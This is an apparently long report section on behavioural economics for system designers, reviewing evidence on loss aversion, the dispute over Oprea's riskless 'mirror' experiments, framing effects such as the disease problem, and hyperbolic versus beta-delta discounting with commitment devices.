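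Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 rests on little evidence. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that it is the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities who made hypothetical choices. Tversky and Kahneman did not report how much the students' estimates varied. Finance researchers have nevertheless used the figure in simulations for decades.

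The published version of that meta-analysis (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a mean lambda of 1.955 (interval 1.820 to 2.102). Nearly 94% of the estimates are above 1. The raw median is lower, at 1.69, because a few very high estimates pull the mean up.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reached a much lower figure, 1.31, in a 2018 meta-analysis. They used only experiments whose raw data they could get, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles, and fitted one model to all of them. Only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion. Using one model removes differences that arise when each team picks its own formula, but their data cover only a small part of the literature. A 2014 meta-analysis of consumers' choices between brands gave an intermediate estimate of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies.

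Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure loss aversion. They often show people a list of coin flips with the same win and different losses, and ask which they would accept. Zeif and Yechiam examined one such list, where the win was always $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss on the list is larger than the win, so errors can only make a person look loss averse. Someone who answered at random would get a lambda of 3.47.

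Zeif and Yechiam then repeated a 2020 study by Kellen Mrkva and colleagues that had defended loss aversion for small sums. With the original list of coin flips, only 23% of participants accepted a flip to win or lose $6. Zeif and Yechiam then balanced the list, so that the possible losses ran from $4 to $8, and put the flips in random order. This time 51% accepted the same flip, about the share expected if people weighed losses and gains equally. Across five studies with 2,001 people, balanced lists produced no loss aversion for small amounts, a lambda of 1.16 when losses averaged $40, and a lambda of 1.54 when they averaged $100.

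The bets in those studies were hypothetical, and $100 is a modest sum, so the results don't establish how people treat losses on a house or a pension. Still, they show that lambda depends on the stakes, which the 1992 formula does not allow when both exponents are the same. They also weaken the case for a single average lambda. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design are associated with a much higher or lower lambda, so it remains unclear how much the list method has inflated estimates across the literature.

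In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker took the criticism further. They argued that people have no general tendency to weigh losses more heavily, that they sometimes weigh gains more, and that much of the supposed evidence for loss aversion shows something else. Turning down a coin flip avoids a loss, but it also means doing nothing, and people often do nothing for reasons unrelated to losses. Zeif and Yechiam tested this by changing the wording. The average lambda was 1.00 when people could "accept" or "reject" a flip, and 0.84 when they chose between the flip and getting zero. Inertia therefore raises lambda slightly, but not enough to explain a value of 2.

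Gal and Rucker are probably right about small sums, but their stronger conclusion, that loss aversion is no more common than its opposite, does not fit the estimates for larger ones. A designer forecasting responses to losses of a few dollars should start with a loss aversion coefficient near 1. For losses around $100, most estimates fall between 1.3 and 2, which leaves the outcome of the sales contract above uncertain.

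Studies of decision weights also establish the direction of the effect but not its size. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. On a scale where 1 means that people respond fully to changes in probability, the average was 0.68, and the model gave a 99% chance that a new study would also find a value below 1. But the best predictor of a study's result was the method the researchers used to elicit choices. Many features of the studies together explained only about a fifth of the variation in this parameter. An estimate made with one format may therefore not hold on a screen that presents choices differently.

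### Preferences and mistakes

So far this section has used lambda to predict what people do. A designer who wants to help users also needs to know whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. In this report, a *mistake* is a choice the person would have made differently if they had fully understood the options and had unlimited ability to work out which one best served their own aims. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call such choices improvable in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* A choice reflects a *preference* if the person would still make it under those conditions. Someone who dreads losing $100 twice as much as they would enjoy winning it makes no mistake by refusing a coin flip that would either win them $150 or lose them $100.

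Choices alone cannot separate loss aversion from confusion, because either could lead a person to refuse the coin flip. The most influential attempt to separate them is an experiment in Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024).

Participants saw 100 boxes with money in them. In a lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In what Oprea calls a *deterministic mirror*, the computer paid the average of all 100 boxes. With $25 in 10 of the boxes and nothing in the rest, the lottery was a 10% chance of $25, and the mirror paid $2.50 for certain. Risk preferences cannot affect what a mirror is worth, so valuing this one at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by going down a list of sure amounts and marking where they would switch between the lottery or mirror and the sure amount.

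People misvalued the mirrors in the same ways that prospect theory describes for lotteries. They overvalued the mirror of a 10% chance of a gain and undervalued the mirror of a 90% chance, and they did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. For example, the mirror of a coin flip that loses $10 or wins $14 pays $2 for certain, but someone who behaves as if losses counted 1.5 times as much as gains (a lambda of 1.5) turns it down.

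The individual results were consistent with this. People who made large errors in mirrors also departed further from the average payoff in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 when Oprea counted only departures in the direction of prospect theory. About 82% of participants showed the pattern in the mirrors, while 14% showed it only in the lotteries. Changing how participants stated their valuations affected their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

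Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a shortcut people take when something is tedious to value, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference. But when Oprea paid students five times as much, loss aversion in the mirrors was only 54% as strong as in the lotteries, so some of it may be a real dislike of losing.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data, and Simonsohn summarised the main results on the blog Data Colada. Participants valued all the lotteries in one block and all the mirrors in another. Before each block they answered comprehension questions about the kind of payment they would value next, and 75% got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued each mirror at exactly its payout and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.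 On this reading, many participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries.

Simonsohn also pointed out a subtler problem, that random answers imitate the fourfold pattern. The possible answers for a 10% chance of $25 run from $0 to $25, so people who pick a row at random will say about $12.50 on average, far above the expected value of $2.50. For a 90% chance, their average will be far below the expected value of $22.50. The data contain plenty of signs of carelessness, since 21% of participants put a higher value on some prospect than on a plainly better one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the share was 12.4%.

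Oprea (2025) replied, in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, that the result depends on using the median. Among people with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departs from the true payoff in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and about three quarters of their errors go that way. Both descriptions of the data are correct, because at least half of this group valued a typical mirror at its true payoff and the rest made lopsided errors. But random answers on such a scale also produce lopsided errors, so we cannot tell from the mean whether people used a shared shortcut or were careless.

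Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach the payment rule. Participants had to correct every wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. On this account, errors early in the training are mostly a sign of low effort, and people who make little effort take shortcuts in lotteries too.

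Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but objects to the inference. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine it to risk. They derived the value function from the way people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, where responses also depend on a starting level and further changes matter less the farther they are from it. Finding the pattern in mirrors therefore supports prospect theory as a description of behaviour, but could undermine the view, which some economists adopted later, that lambda is a taste.

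Bernheim and colleagues collected new data from more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions to study two other patterns: a strong preference for sure amounts when the stakes are small, and the *common ratio effect*. In the common ratio effect, a person prefers a sure sum to a risky one but switches after both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, which violates expected utility theory. Participants chose between a gamble that paid $30 with some probability and a sure sum $1 above or below the gamble's average payoff, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure sum half the time.

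One of their experiments copied Oprea's display and reminded some participants that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Those participants took the sure sum in 76% of the risky choices and 53% of the riskless ones. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, with or without the reminder, the figures were 81% and 49%, and the common ratio effect in the riskless tasks was zero.

This bears on Oprea's reply. If comprehension errors only identified people who make little effort, the people who made them should also show stronger patterns in the risky tasks, but in Bernheim and colleagues' data their patterns were slightly weaker. In another of their experiments, comprehension errors predicted which participants would later describe a riskless option as risky, even though everyone had received corrections. Participants did this in 12% of the riskless tasks, and those cases produced most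 of the apparent risk aversion.

The new experiments are stronger evidence than either side's reading of the 2024 data, because they were larger and measured understanding of each option separately. They show that a mirror is an unreliable way to find mistakes, but they did not test loss aversion and do not prove that risky choices are sound. Bernheim and colleagues also found that checking whether people understand the payoffs misses a good share of plain errors in the riskless tasks, so it may miss errors in lotteries too.

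Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, reply to a different part of that study, on whether people's doubts about their own choices reveal mistakes. They argue that economists have not settled whether small-stakes caution and the common ratio effect are mistakes. They suggest a third possibility, that people have preferences but only imperfect access to them. A person may be unsure what a 75% chance of $80 is worth to them, and their answer then tends towards a safe or middling value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea have used mirrors of delayed payments to make a related argument about impatience.

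### Serving the preference or correcting the mistake

A system that only forecasts behaviour can ignore the dispute over whether loss aversion comes from dread or from confusion. The firm with the sales contract needs to know whether staff will sign, and staff with a lambda of 2 will refuse in either case. The dispute matters for a system that makes recommendations, because its recommendations depend on what the user would gain.

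Suppose an insurance customer will pay $3.34 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25. Over 40 such risks, the customer pays about $134 in premiums to avoid expected losses totaling $100. An adviser should recommend the policy if the choice reflects a preference, because the extra $34 then buys peace of mind. If the choice is a mistake, the customer gets nothing for the extra $34, and the adviser should say so.

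Oprea's position favours the second course, because it holds that welfare analysis should respect little in these patterns. Wakker's leads to a more exact version of that course. He points to his work with Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto, which treats loss aversion and decision weights as biases, measures them, and removes them from people's answers to recover the underlying utilities. Suppose a customer wants a win of $220 before risking $100 on a coin flip. With an exponent of 0.88, this implies a lambda of 2. An adviser who sets lambda back to 1 will recommend any such flip with a win above $100. The procedure works only if lambda is a bias. For a patient who truly dreads losing mobility more than they would welcome an equal improvement, it would lead to the wrong treatment.

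Bernheim and colleagues think it is worse to label a real preference a mistake than to label a mistake a real preference. The first error gives a planner grounds for overruling a free choice, so they want a high standard of proof before a choice is called a mistake. Their data give some reason to be careful about calling a preference for the sure amount a mistake. People who described the risky options correctly took the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for people who described them wrongly.

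Other evidence favours correction, since a preference that disappears with practice is a poor basis for a service. Oprea cites experiments in which caution over small stakes and distorted weighting of probabilities fade as people gain experience, and two studies in which people endorsed the rules of expected utility while their own choices broke them.

An adviser can often learn more by changing what the customer sees. Suppose a customer refuses a single coin flip that would win $150 or lose $100. Twenty such flips gain $500 on average and lose money only about 13% of the time, so even someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (a lambda of 2) would accept them if they judged the total. If the customer sees those figures and accepts the twenty flips, the refusal was a mistake that came from looking at each flip alone, and the adviser did not have to assume that in advance. If the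 customer still refuses, that is better evidence of a preference than any average lambda. This works for small, repeated risks such as deductibles and extended warranties. There is far less evidence on whether the fear of losing persists after a full explanation when the stakes are large and the decision is made only once, as with a house purchase or an operation.

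## Framing

A *frame* is one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes. A *framing effect* is a difference in what people choose or judge when only the frame changes. Framing effects violate invariance, so they never occur under the rational benchmark. Prospect theory allows for them because a change of wording can move the reference point and turn a gain into a loss.

### Three kinds of frame

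Researchers usually sort framing effects into three kinds, following a 1998 review by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth. *Attribute framing* describes one property of a thing in either positive or negative terms. Ground beef can be labelled 75% lean or 25% fat, and people think better of it when the label gives the lean share. In *risky-choice framing*, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or as losses. In *goal framing*, a message encourages an action by stressing either the benefit of doing it or the harm of not doing it. A dentist can tell a patient that people who floss keep more of their teeth, or that people who don't floss lose more of them.

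Changing the default is different from changing how the options are described. One pension form might enrol employees unless they tick a box, and another only if they tick it. Both forms can describe the pension in the same words, but they have different results for an employee who does nothing. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, place defaults under a separate rule, that the method of asking should not change how a person ranks the options.

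Adding information is different from reframing it. A label that reads "75% lean, when most packs are 85% lean" gives shoppers a fact they may not have had, so a rational shopper could well change their mind. If a company rewrites a message, changes the default option and adds a comparison all at once, it cannot tell how much of the result came from framing.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment appears in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, then chose between two programs for fighting it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

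| | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: **72%** | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: **28%** |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: **22%** | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: **78%** |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two rows offer the same choice. The share choosing the sure program fell by 50 percentage points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

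Prospect theory explains the result by a change in reference point. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. With the 1992 estimates, the sure program in the first version has a value of 200^0.88 = 105.9 and the gamble has a value of w(1/3) × 600^0.88 = 0.336 × 278.5 = 93.6, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the sure program.

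In the second version both options are losses, so lambda cancels out. Without it, the loss from the sure program is 400^0.88 = 194.9 and the loss from the gamble is w(2/3) × 600^0.88 = 0.564 × 278.5 = 157.0. The gamble is 0.81 times as bad, so we would expect people to choose it.

The two preferences come from different parts of the formula. The weight on a one-third chance is almost exactly one third, so the caution about gains comes from the curve of the value function, on which 600 lives are worth less than three times as much as 200. For losses, the curve alone would make the gamble 0.95 times as bad as the sure program. Most of the gamble's appeal comes from the decision weight, which counts a 67% chance of disaster as 56%.

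### How well the result holds up

Many Labs, the project that tested anchoring in 36 samples, also repeated the disease problem and found an effect of d = 0.60. If people split evenly between the two programs overall, that effect would mean about 63% chose the sure program in one version and 37% in the other. This 26-point gap is roughly half the original.

Several teams repeated the problem in 2020, when many people had been thinking about epidemics for months. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports an effect of d = 0.69. Among its 1,652 American participants, d was 0.75, compared with 0.63 among the Americans in Many Labs.

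Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, found a much smaller effect. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and they could choose one of two slower ways of reopening, with the same odds as in the original problem. The share choosing the sure option was only about 5 points higher when the question mentioned lives saved than when it mentioned deaths. About a third of the sample read each version, so the margin of error is around 8 points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with a true gap of 10 points, but not with one of 26.

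The survey found larger framing effects among people who seemed closest to the pandemic. The gap between wordings was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, compared with 6 points among those who did not. It was 14 points among people who said they had lost sleep worrying about the pandemic. These groups are too small to settle the matter, but the results run against the idea that people ignore wording when a question feels real.

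The wording may also explain the result. The version about lives saved described saving "200 of those 600 people", which reminds readers of the other 400. Gaines doubts this explanation because the answers that differed most from the original came from people who read about deaths.

Gaines also collected 11 estimates from six other articles that repeated the problem in 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, and most were at least as large as the one in Many Labs. One small effect among a dozen doesn't overturn the finding, but it does suggest that framing may have little effect in a particular message. All of these choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what officials or patients do when real lives are at stake.

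Framing has a weaker effect on moral judgements, such as whether it is wrong to harm some people to help others. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and excluded any whose two versions differed in their facts. The average effect was d = 0.50 in experiments that showed each person one version. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22, so about 59% of one group would score above the average person in the other.

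### What the wording leaves out

The standard disease problem gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but only part of the outcome of the sure program. Readers learn either that 200 people will be saved, without being told about the other 400, or that 400 people will die, without being told about the other 200. They therefore see only the good side of the sure program in one version and only its bad side in the other.

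To measure how much mismatched descriptions matter, DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, described each option by its good side, its bad side or both. This gives nine ways to write the problem in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, which makes 81 possible comparisons. They tested 906 people online and 521 students. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who chose between a sure option and a gamble in four situations: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the share who chose the gamble in the 2026 experiment, with the wording adapted to the original 600-lives problem.

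| Gain wording | Loss wording | Chose gamble, gains | Chose gamble, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: "200 saved", gamble in full | Standard: "400 die", gamble in full | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full | Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "200 saved" or "2/3 chance that none are saved" | "400 die" or "1/3 chance that none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| "400 not saved" or "1/3 chance that 600 are saved" | "200 do not die" or "2/3 chance that 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% |

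Every statement in the table is true of the same two programs. The gap is 24 points with the standard wording and 10 points when both options are fully described. It grows to 71 points in the third row and reverses in the last row, where people gamble far more often for gains than for losses.

Earlier studies found that full descriptions eliminated the effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 people in that comparison, while DeKay's had 477. The remaining 10 points are good evidence that some of the effect persists even when the descriptions are complete. They also suggest that more than half of the usual effect comes from what the descriptions omit.

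Prospect theory gives a value of zero to an outcome in which nobody is saved, so mentioning that outcome or leaving it out should make no difference to people's choices. Experiments have found otherwise. In a 2010 experiment by Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner that used the usual wording, 30% of participants chose the gamble when outcomes were described as gains and 61% when they were described as losses. When the descriptions of the gamble left out the zero outcome, the shares were 52% and 48%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, found the same pattern among 1,119 people in China, and again in further studies with other probabilities and with options whose average results differed.

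Fuzzy-trace theory explains framing effects by proposing that people reduce numbers to their gist. "200 saved" becomes "some people are saved", and the gamble becomes "some are saved or none are", so the sure program looks better. In the version about deaths, "some die" looks worse than "some die or none do". If the gamble's description leaves out the zero outcome, both options become "some", and people have no reason to prefer either. But the theory predicts no framing effect when both options are described completely, and DeKay found an effect in that case.

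In DeKay's own model, a description scores +1 if it gives only the good side, −1 if it gives only the bad side and 0 if it gives both, and people lean towards the option with the higher score. The model also treats "400 will not be saved" as milder than "nobody will be saved". When fitted to the data, it implies that the effect for complete descriptions should be 39% as large as the standard one, close to the 10 points out of 24 in the table. The match is close partly because DeKay estimated the mildness of "not saved" from these same choices, though the model also outperformed the versions of fuzzy-trace theory on the 2024 data.

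A user model that adds a fixed bonus for "gain framing" would get the size of the effect wrong for many messages and the direction wrong for some. The model has to account for which outcomes each message mentions.

### The argument that framing effects are irrational

Tversky and Kahneman compared a change of frame to a change of viewpoint. Just as the taller of two mountains should not look shorter when the observer moves, a preference between two options should not reverse when the wording changes.

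1. The two descriptions are equivalent: they give the same outcomes the same probabilities.
2. The reader takes them as equivalent and learns the same thing from each.
3. A rational person makes the same choice under descriptions that are equivalent for them.

If all three are true, anyone who would choose differently under the two descriptions departs from rational choice. Critics have attacked each one.

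David Mandel argued in 2014 that people don't read the two descriptions in the disease problem as equivalent. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be. Read that way, the sure program saves between 200 and 600 people. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, no more than 200 survive. It would then be sensible to prefer the first version of the sure program to the second.

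Mandel added the word "exactly" to the numbers to test whether the framing effect depends on people reading them as "at least". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program in the version about lives saved and 26% in the version about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. When asked, 64% of participants said they had understood the numbers as "at least", and only they showed a framing effect.

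This evidence has not held up well. The drop in Mandel's experiment could have been chance (p = 0.293). Simmons and Nelson (*Exactly*, Data Colada, 2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition instead of 38 and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Simonsohn had recently found 63% against 25% among 250 students in a yearly class exercise that uses the same word. Claus and Walch (*Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, 2024) found a smaller effect in German, 51.9% against 34.6%, among 52 students who each saw both versions with other tasks in between.

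Claus and Walch also object that Mandel asked people what the numbers meant straight after they chose, so people may have picked the reading that justified their choice. When Claus put other tasks in between, 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and this group also showed a framing effect.

A further experiment by Claus and Walch tested whether wording matters apart from the numbers it allows. "Up to 200" and "at most 200" set the same ceiling. If only the possible numbers mattered, both phrases should make the sure program look worse when outcomes are described as lives saved and better when they are described as deaths. "At most" did reverse the usual framing effect, but "up to" left it in place. Reading "200" as "at least 200" may well add to the effect for some people, but the effect does not depend on it. That reading also seems hard to apply to gambles for money, where, as McKenzie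 and colleagues point out, similar reversals occur and nobody takes a prize of $500 to mean $500 or more.

**Does the choice of words carry information?** The second premise can fail even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, because speakers do not choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. In one experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. The experimenter then asked for "a half-empty cup", and participants tended to hand over the one that had been full. In another, people reporting on a research team were more likely to give its number of successes if they had read that the team was strong.

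A listener who knows how speakers choose frames can use Bayes's rule to learn from the choice, and would be wrong to ignore it. Suppose doctors quote a survival rate rather than a mortality rate for 80% of the treatments that are better than the usual one, and for 40% of those that aren't. A patient who thinks the two cases equally likely, and then hears a survival rate, should raise their probability that the treatment is better from 50% to 67%.

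McKenzie and colleagues cite basketball experiments that show people making this inference. Participants rated a player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". Other participants guessed a lower success rate for a typical player after reading about shots made than after reading about shots missed. A third group read the player's full record, both shots made and shots missed, together with one of those guesses, and their ratings showed the same framing effect even though the record itself was unframed. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess, but the wording of a medical question affected them as much as anyone else.

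This is a convincing account of attribute framing, but people can be wrong to infer anything from the wording. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the frames at random, so the wording carries no information. Participants cannot know that, and their habit of drawing inferences from wording serves them well in ordinary conversation. But outside the laboratory, many frames come from people with something to sell. If a shop prints the lean percentage on every pack of beef, good or bad, its choice to state lean rather than fat reveals nothing about the beef, and a shopper who thinks better of the beef because of that choice is mistaken. When a system picks the more flattering wording for each user, that choice is equally uninformative.

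McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not extend to the disease problem, where the same wording covers both programs. For the account to explain the result, officials who talk about lives saved would have to be hinting that the sure program is better, and nobody has shown that they are.

**Must a rational person have a preference?** The third premise assumes that one option is better for the person than the other, or that the two are exactly equal. In the disease problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved is indifferent and loses nothing by choosing according to the wording. This defence of framing effects doesn't apply when one option is better on average, and Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns when one was better by about a fifth.

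McKenzie and colleagues argue more broadly that people's preferences may be incomplete. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. If a person can't rank two options, choosing one under one description and the other under another is inconsistent, but neither choice is worse than the other. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two job offers should take whichever one adds $50 to the salary, while someone who can't rank them may still be unable to after the raise. People may be similarly unable to rank saving 200 people for certain against a chance of saving everyone.

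This defence is hard to test, because almost any inconsistent pair of choices could come from an incomplete preference, and an observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether it did. Kahneman and Tversky's approach was to let people see both versions and judge for themselves. In 1984 they reported, without giving figures, that people who noticed their conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent.

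The evidence is mixed on whether people think both versions should get the same answer. In two experiments Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered the disease problem inconsistently said that they should. In a newer experiment, McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions of a similar problem and asked them to rate, from −3 to 3, whether it was reasonable to answer them differently. The average was 0.4, slightly toward reasonable, and it was 1.3 among those who had answered differently themselves. Reading arguments for and against giving the same answer barely changed the ratings.

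These ratings are weak evidence for either side, because people have an interest in defending an answer they have just given and the analysis covers only the 53% who passed a difficult comprehension question. But the ratings do undercut the claim that everyone who shows a framing effect regrets it, so an adviser who wants to correct the effect can't assume that the user will be grateful.

### When a frame costs money

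Another experiment in the 1981 paper avoids most of these objections. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two choices together and then make both.

- A sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- A sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

As prospect theory predicts, 84% took the sure gain and 87% gambled on the loss. The 73% who did both ended up with a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair of choices, which only 3% made, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

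The people who chose the worse combination made a mistake, since the other combination was $10 better in every case. Their choice can't be explained by the meaning of "200", a hint from the speaker or incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such pairs of choices expose a real error, but they doubt that many decisions outside the laboratory have this structure, since Tversky and Kahneman picked the amounts so that the two combinations would differ only slightly. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that many decisions do have it. They thought that people make many simultaneous decisions one at a time, and that in cases such as choosing investments they could not combine the options without a computer even if they wanted to. Software that shows an investor the combined result of several choices can remove this error without anyone having to decide which frame is right.

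## Discounting the future

The rational benchmark for choosing between rewards at different dates is exponential discounting, in which every day of waiting shrinks a reward's value by the same factor, δ (delta). A preference between two dated rewards therefore can't reverse merely because both have come nearer. People often do reverse their plans, as when someone sets an alarm for a six o'clock run and turns it off at six. The benchmark allows this change of mind if they have learned something new, such as that they slept badly or that it is raining, but not if only the date has changed.

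### Two formulas that allow reversals

Psychologists usually describe this behaviour with *hyperbolic discounting*, which the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987. The value today of an amount A after a delay of D days is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means more impatience. Each extra day takes off a smaller share of the value than the day before. Take k = 0.05 and a choice between $100 on some date and $120 a week after it. When the first date is 30 days away, the $100 is worth $40.00 and the $120 is worth $42.11, so the person plans to wait. At 15 days the two are worth the same, and from then on the person prefers the $100.

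Economists mostly use *quasi-hyperbolic* or *beta-delta* discounting, which David Laibson made popular in 1997. A stream of consumption x_0, x_1, …, x_T is worth

U = u(x_0) + β × Σ δ^t × u(x_t), summing over t from 1 to T

β (beta) measures *present bias*. When β = 1, the formula is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, it reduces the value of everything that isn't available now by a fixed proportion, on top of the ordinary discount for waiting. The table uses β = 0.7, assumes each dollar is worth the same, and omits δ because daily discounting is negligible over a month.

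| | Value of $100 | Value of $120 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $100 |
| In 30 days or in 31 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $120 |

After 30 days the person faces the choice in the first row and takes the $100 they had planned to pass up. They would wait another day only for more than $142.86.

The reversal happens at different times under the two formulas. A beta-delta chooser switches only when the smaller reward is available immediately, whereas the hyperbolic chooser above switches 15 days earlier. A bank that asks customers to lock in a transfer the day before payday would be in time for the beta-delta chooser but too late for the hyperbolic one. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that few studies compare how well the formulas fit, because psychologists and economists run different kinds of experiment.

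### Foreseeing the reversal

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on whether they know about their bias. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished two types in 1999. A *sophisticated* chooser knows their β and predicts their reversals correctly. A *naive* chooser believes their future β is 1 and is surprised by each reversal. People can also be partly naive and expect a weaker bias than they have.

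The difference affects what people will pay for a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes or penalises an option they expect to regret. Suppose the person in the table can pay today to lock in the $120 for day 31. A sophisticated chooser knows that without the lock they will take the $100, which is worth $70 to them now, while the $120 is worth $84, so they would pay up to $14. A naive chooser expects to wait anyway and pays nothing. A partly naive person who thinks their β will be 0.85 also pays nothing, because 0.85 × 120 = 102, which is enough to make them expect to wait.

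Self-knowledge can also prevent delay without a commitment device. Suppose an expense claim takes 60 minutes today, and each day's delay adds 6 minutes because the details fade. With β = 0.7, tomorrow's 66 minutes feel like 46 today, so a naive person plans to do the claim tomorrow, and makes the same choice every day. A sophisticated person who foresees that putting it off would mean a five-day delay compares 60 minutes now with 0.7 × 90 = 63, and does it now.

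Some people do choose commitment. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money until a date or target they had set, and 28% of them opened one. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found field evidence of naivety in a 2006 study of American health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them over $17, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. The high price alone does not prove naivety, because a sophisticated member might pay extra for a contract that makes each visit free. But members on monthly contracts, who could cancel at any time, were more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a whole year, which suggests that they kept meaning to cancel.

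However, demand for commitment is a poor measure of self-knowledge. In a later gym experiment by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, about half of the people who accepted a contract penalising them for going too seldom also accepted one penalising them for going too often. Telling participants about their time inconsistency lowered demand for the contracts. Some people who sign up are confused or agreeable, so a company can't assume that the users who want a lock-in feature need it.

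A better method is to ask people to predict their own choices. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) hired people online to transcribe strings of characters over three consecutive days and paid them in full on the third. Participants chose how much to do at several wages, for that day and for later days, and predicted what they would choose when the later days came. The 80 people in the final analysis took on 14% more tasks for future days than for the same day. They expected a gap about three quarters as large. Estimates of β for work ran from 0.70 to 0.79, while the β that people expected of themselves ran from 0.80 to 0.88. Most people seem to know the direction of their bias but underestimate its size, though in the simplest comparison the difference between the expected and actual gaps could be due to chance.

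### Impatience and distrust

A person who takes $100 today over $120 tomorrow may be present-biased, or may simply be impatient or short of cash. Telling these apart requires a second question that offers the same choice with both dates moved into the future.

| Today or tomorrow | In 30 days or in 31 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | Impatient, but consistent |
| $120 | $120 | Patient and consistent |
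| $100 | $120 | Present bias, or distrust |
| $120 | $100 | Future bias |

Impatience explains why someone saves little in general, but not why they break their own plans, pay for commitment devices or fail to cancel a subscription. Cheung describes a German survey item, "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow", which predicted people's choices when the sooner payment was immediate but not when it was deferred. A general question about patience would not capture this difference.

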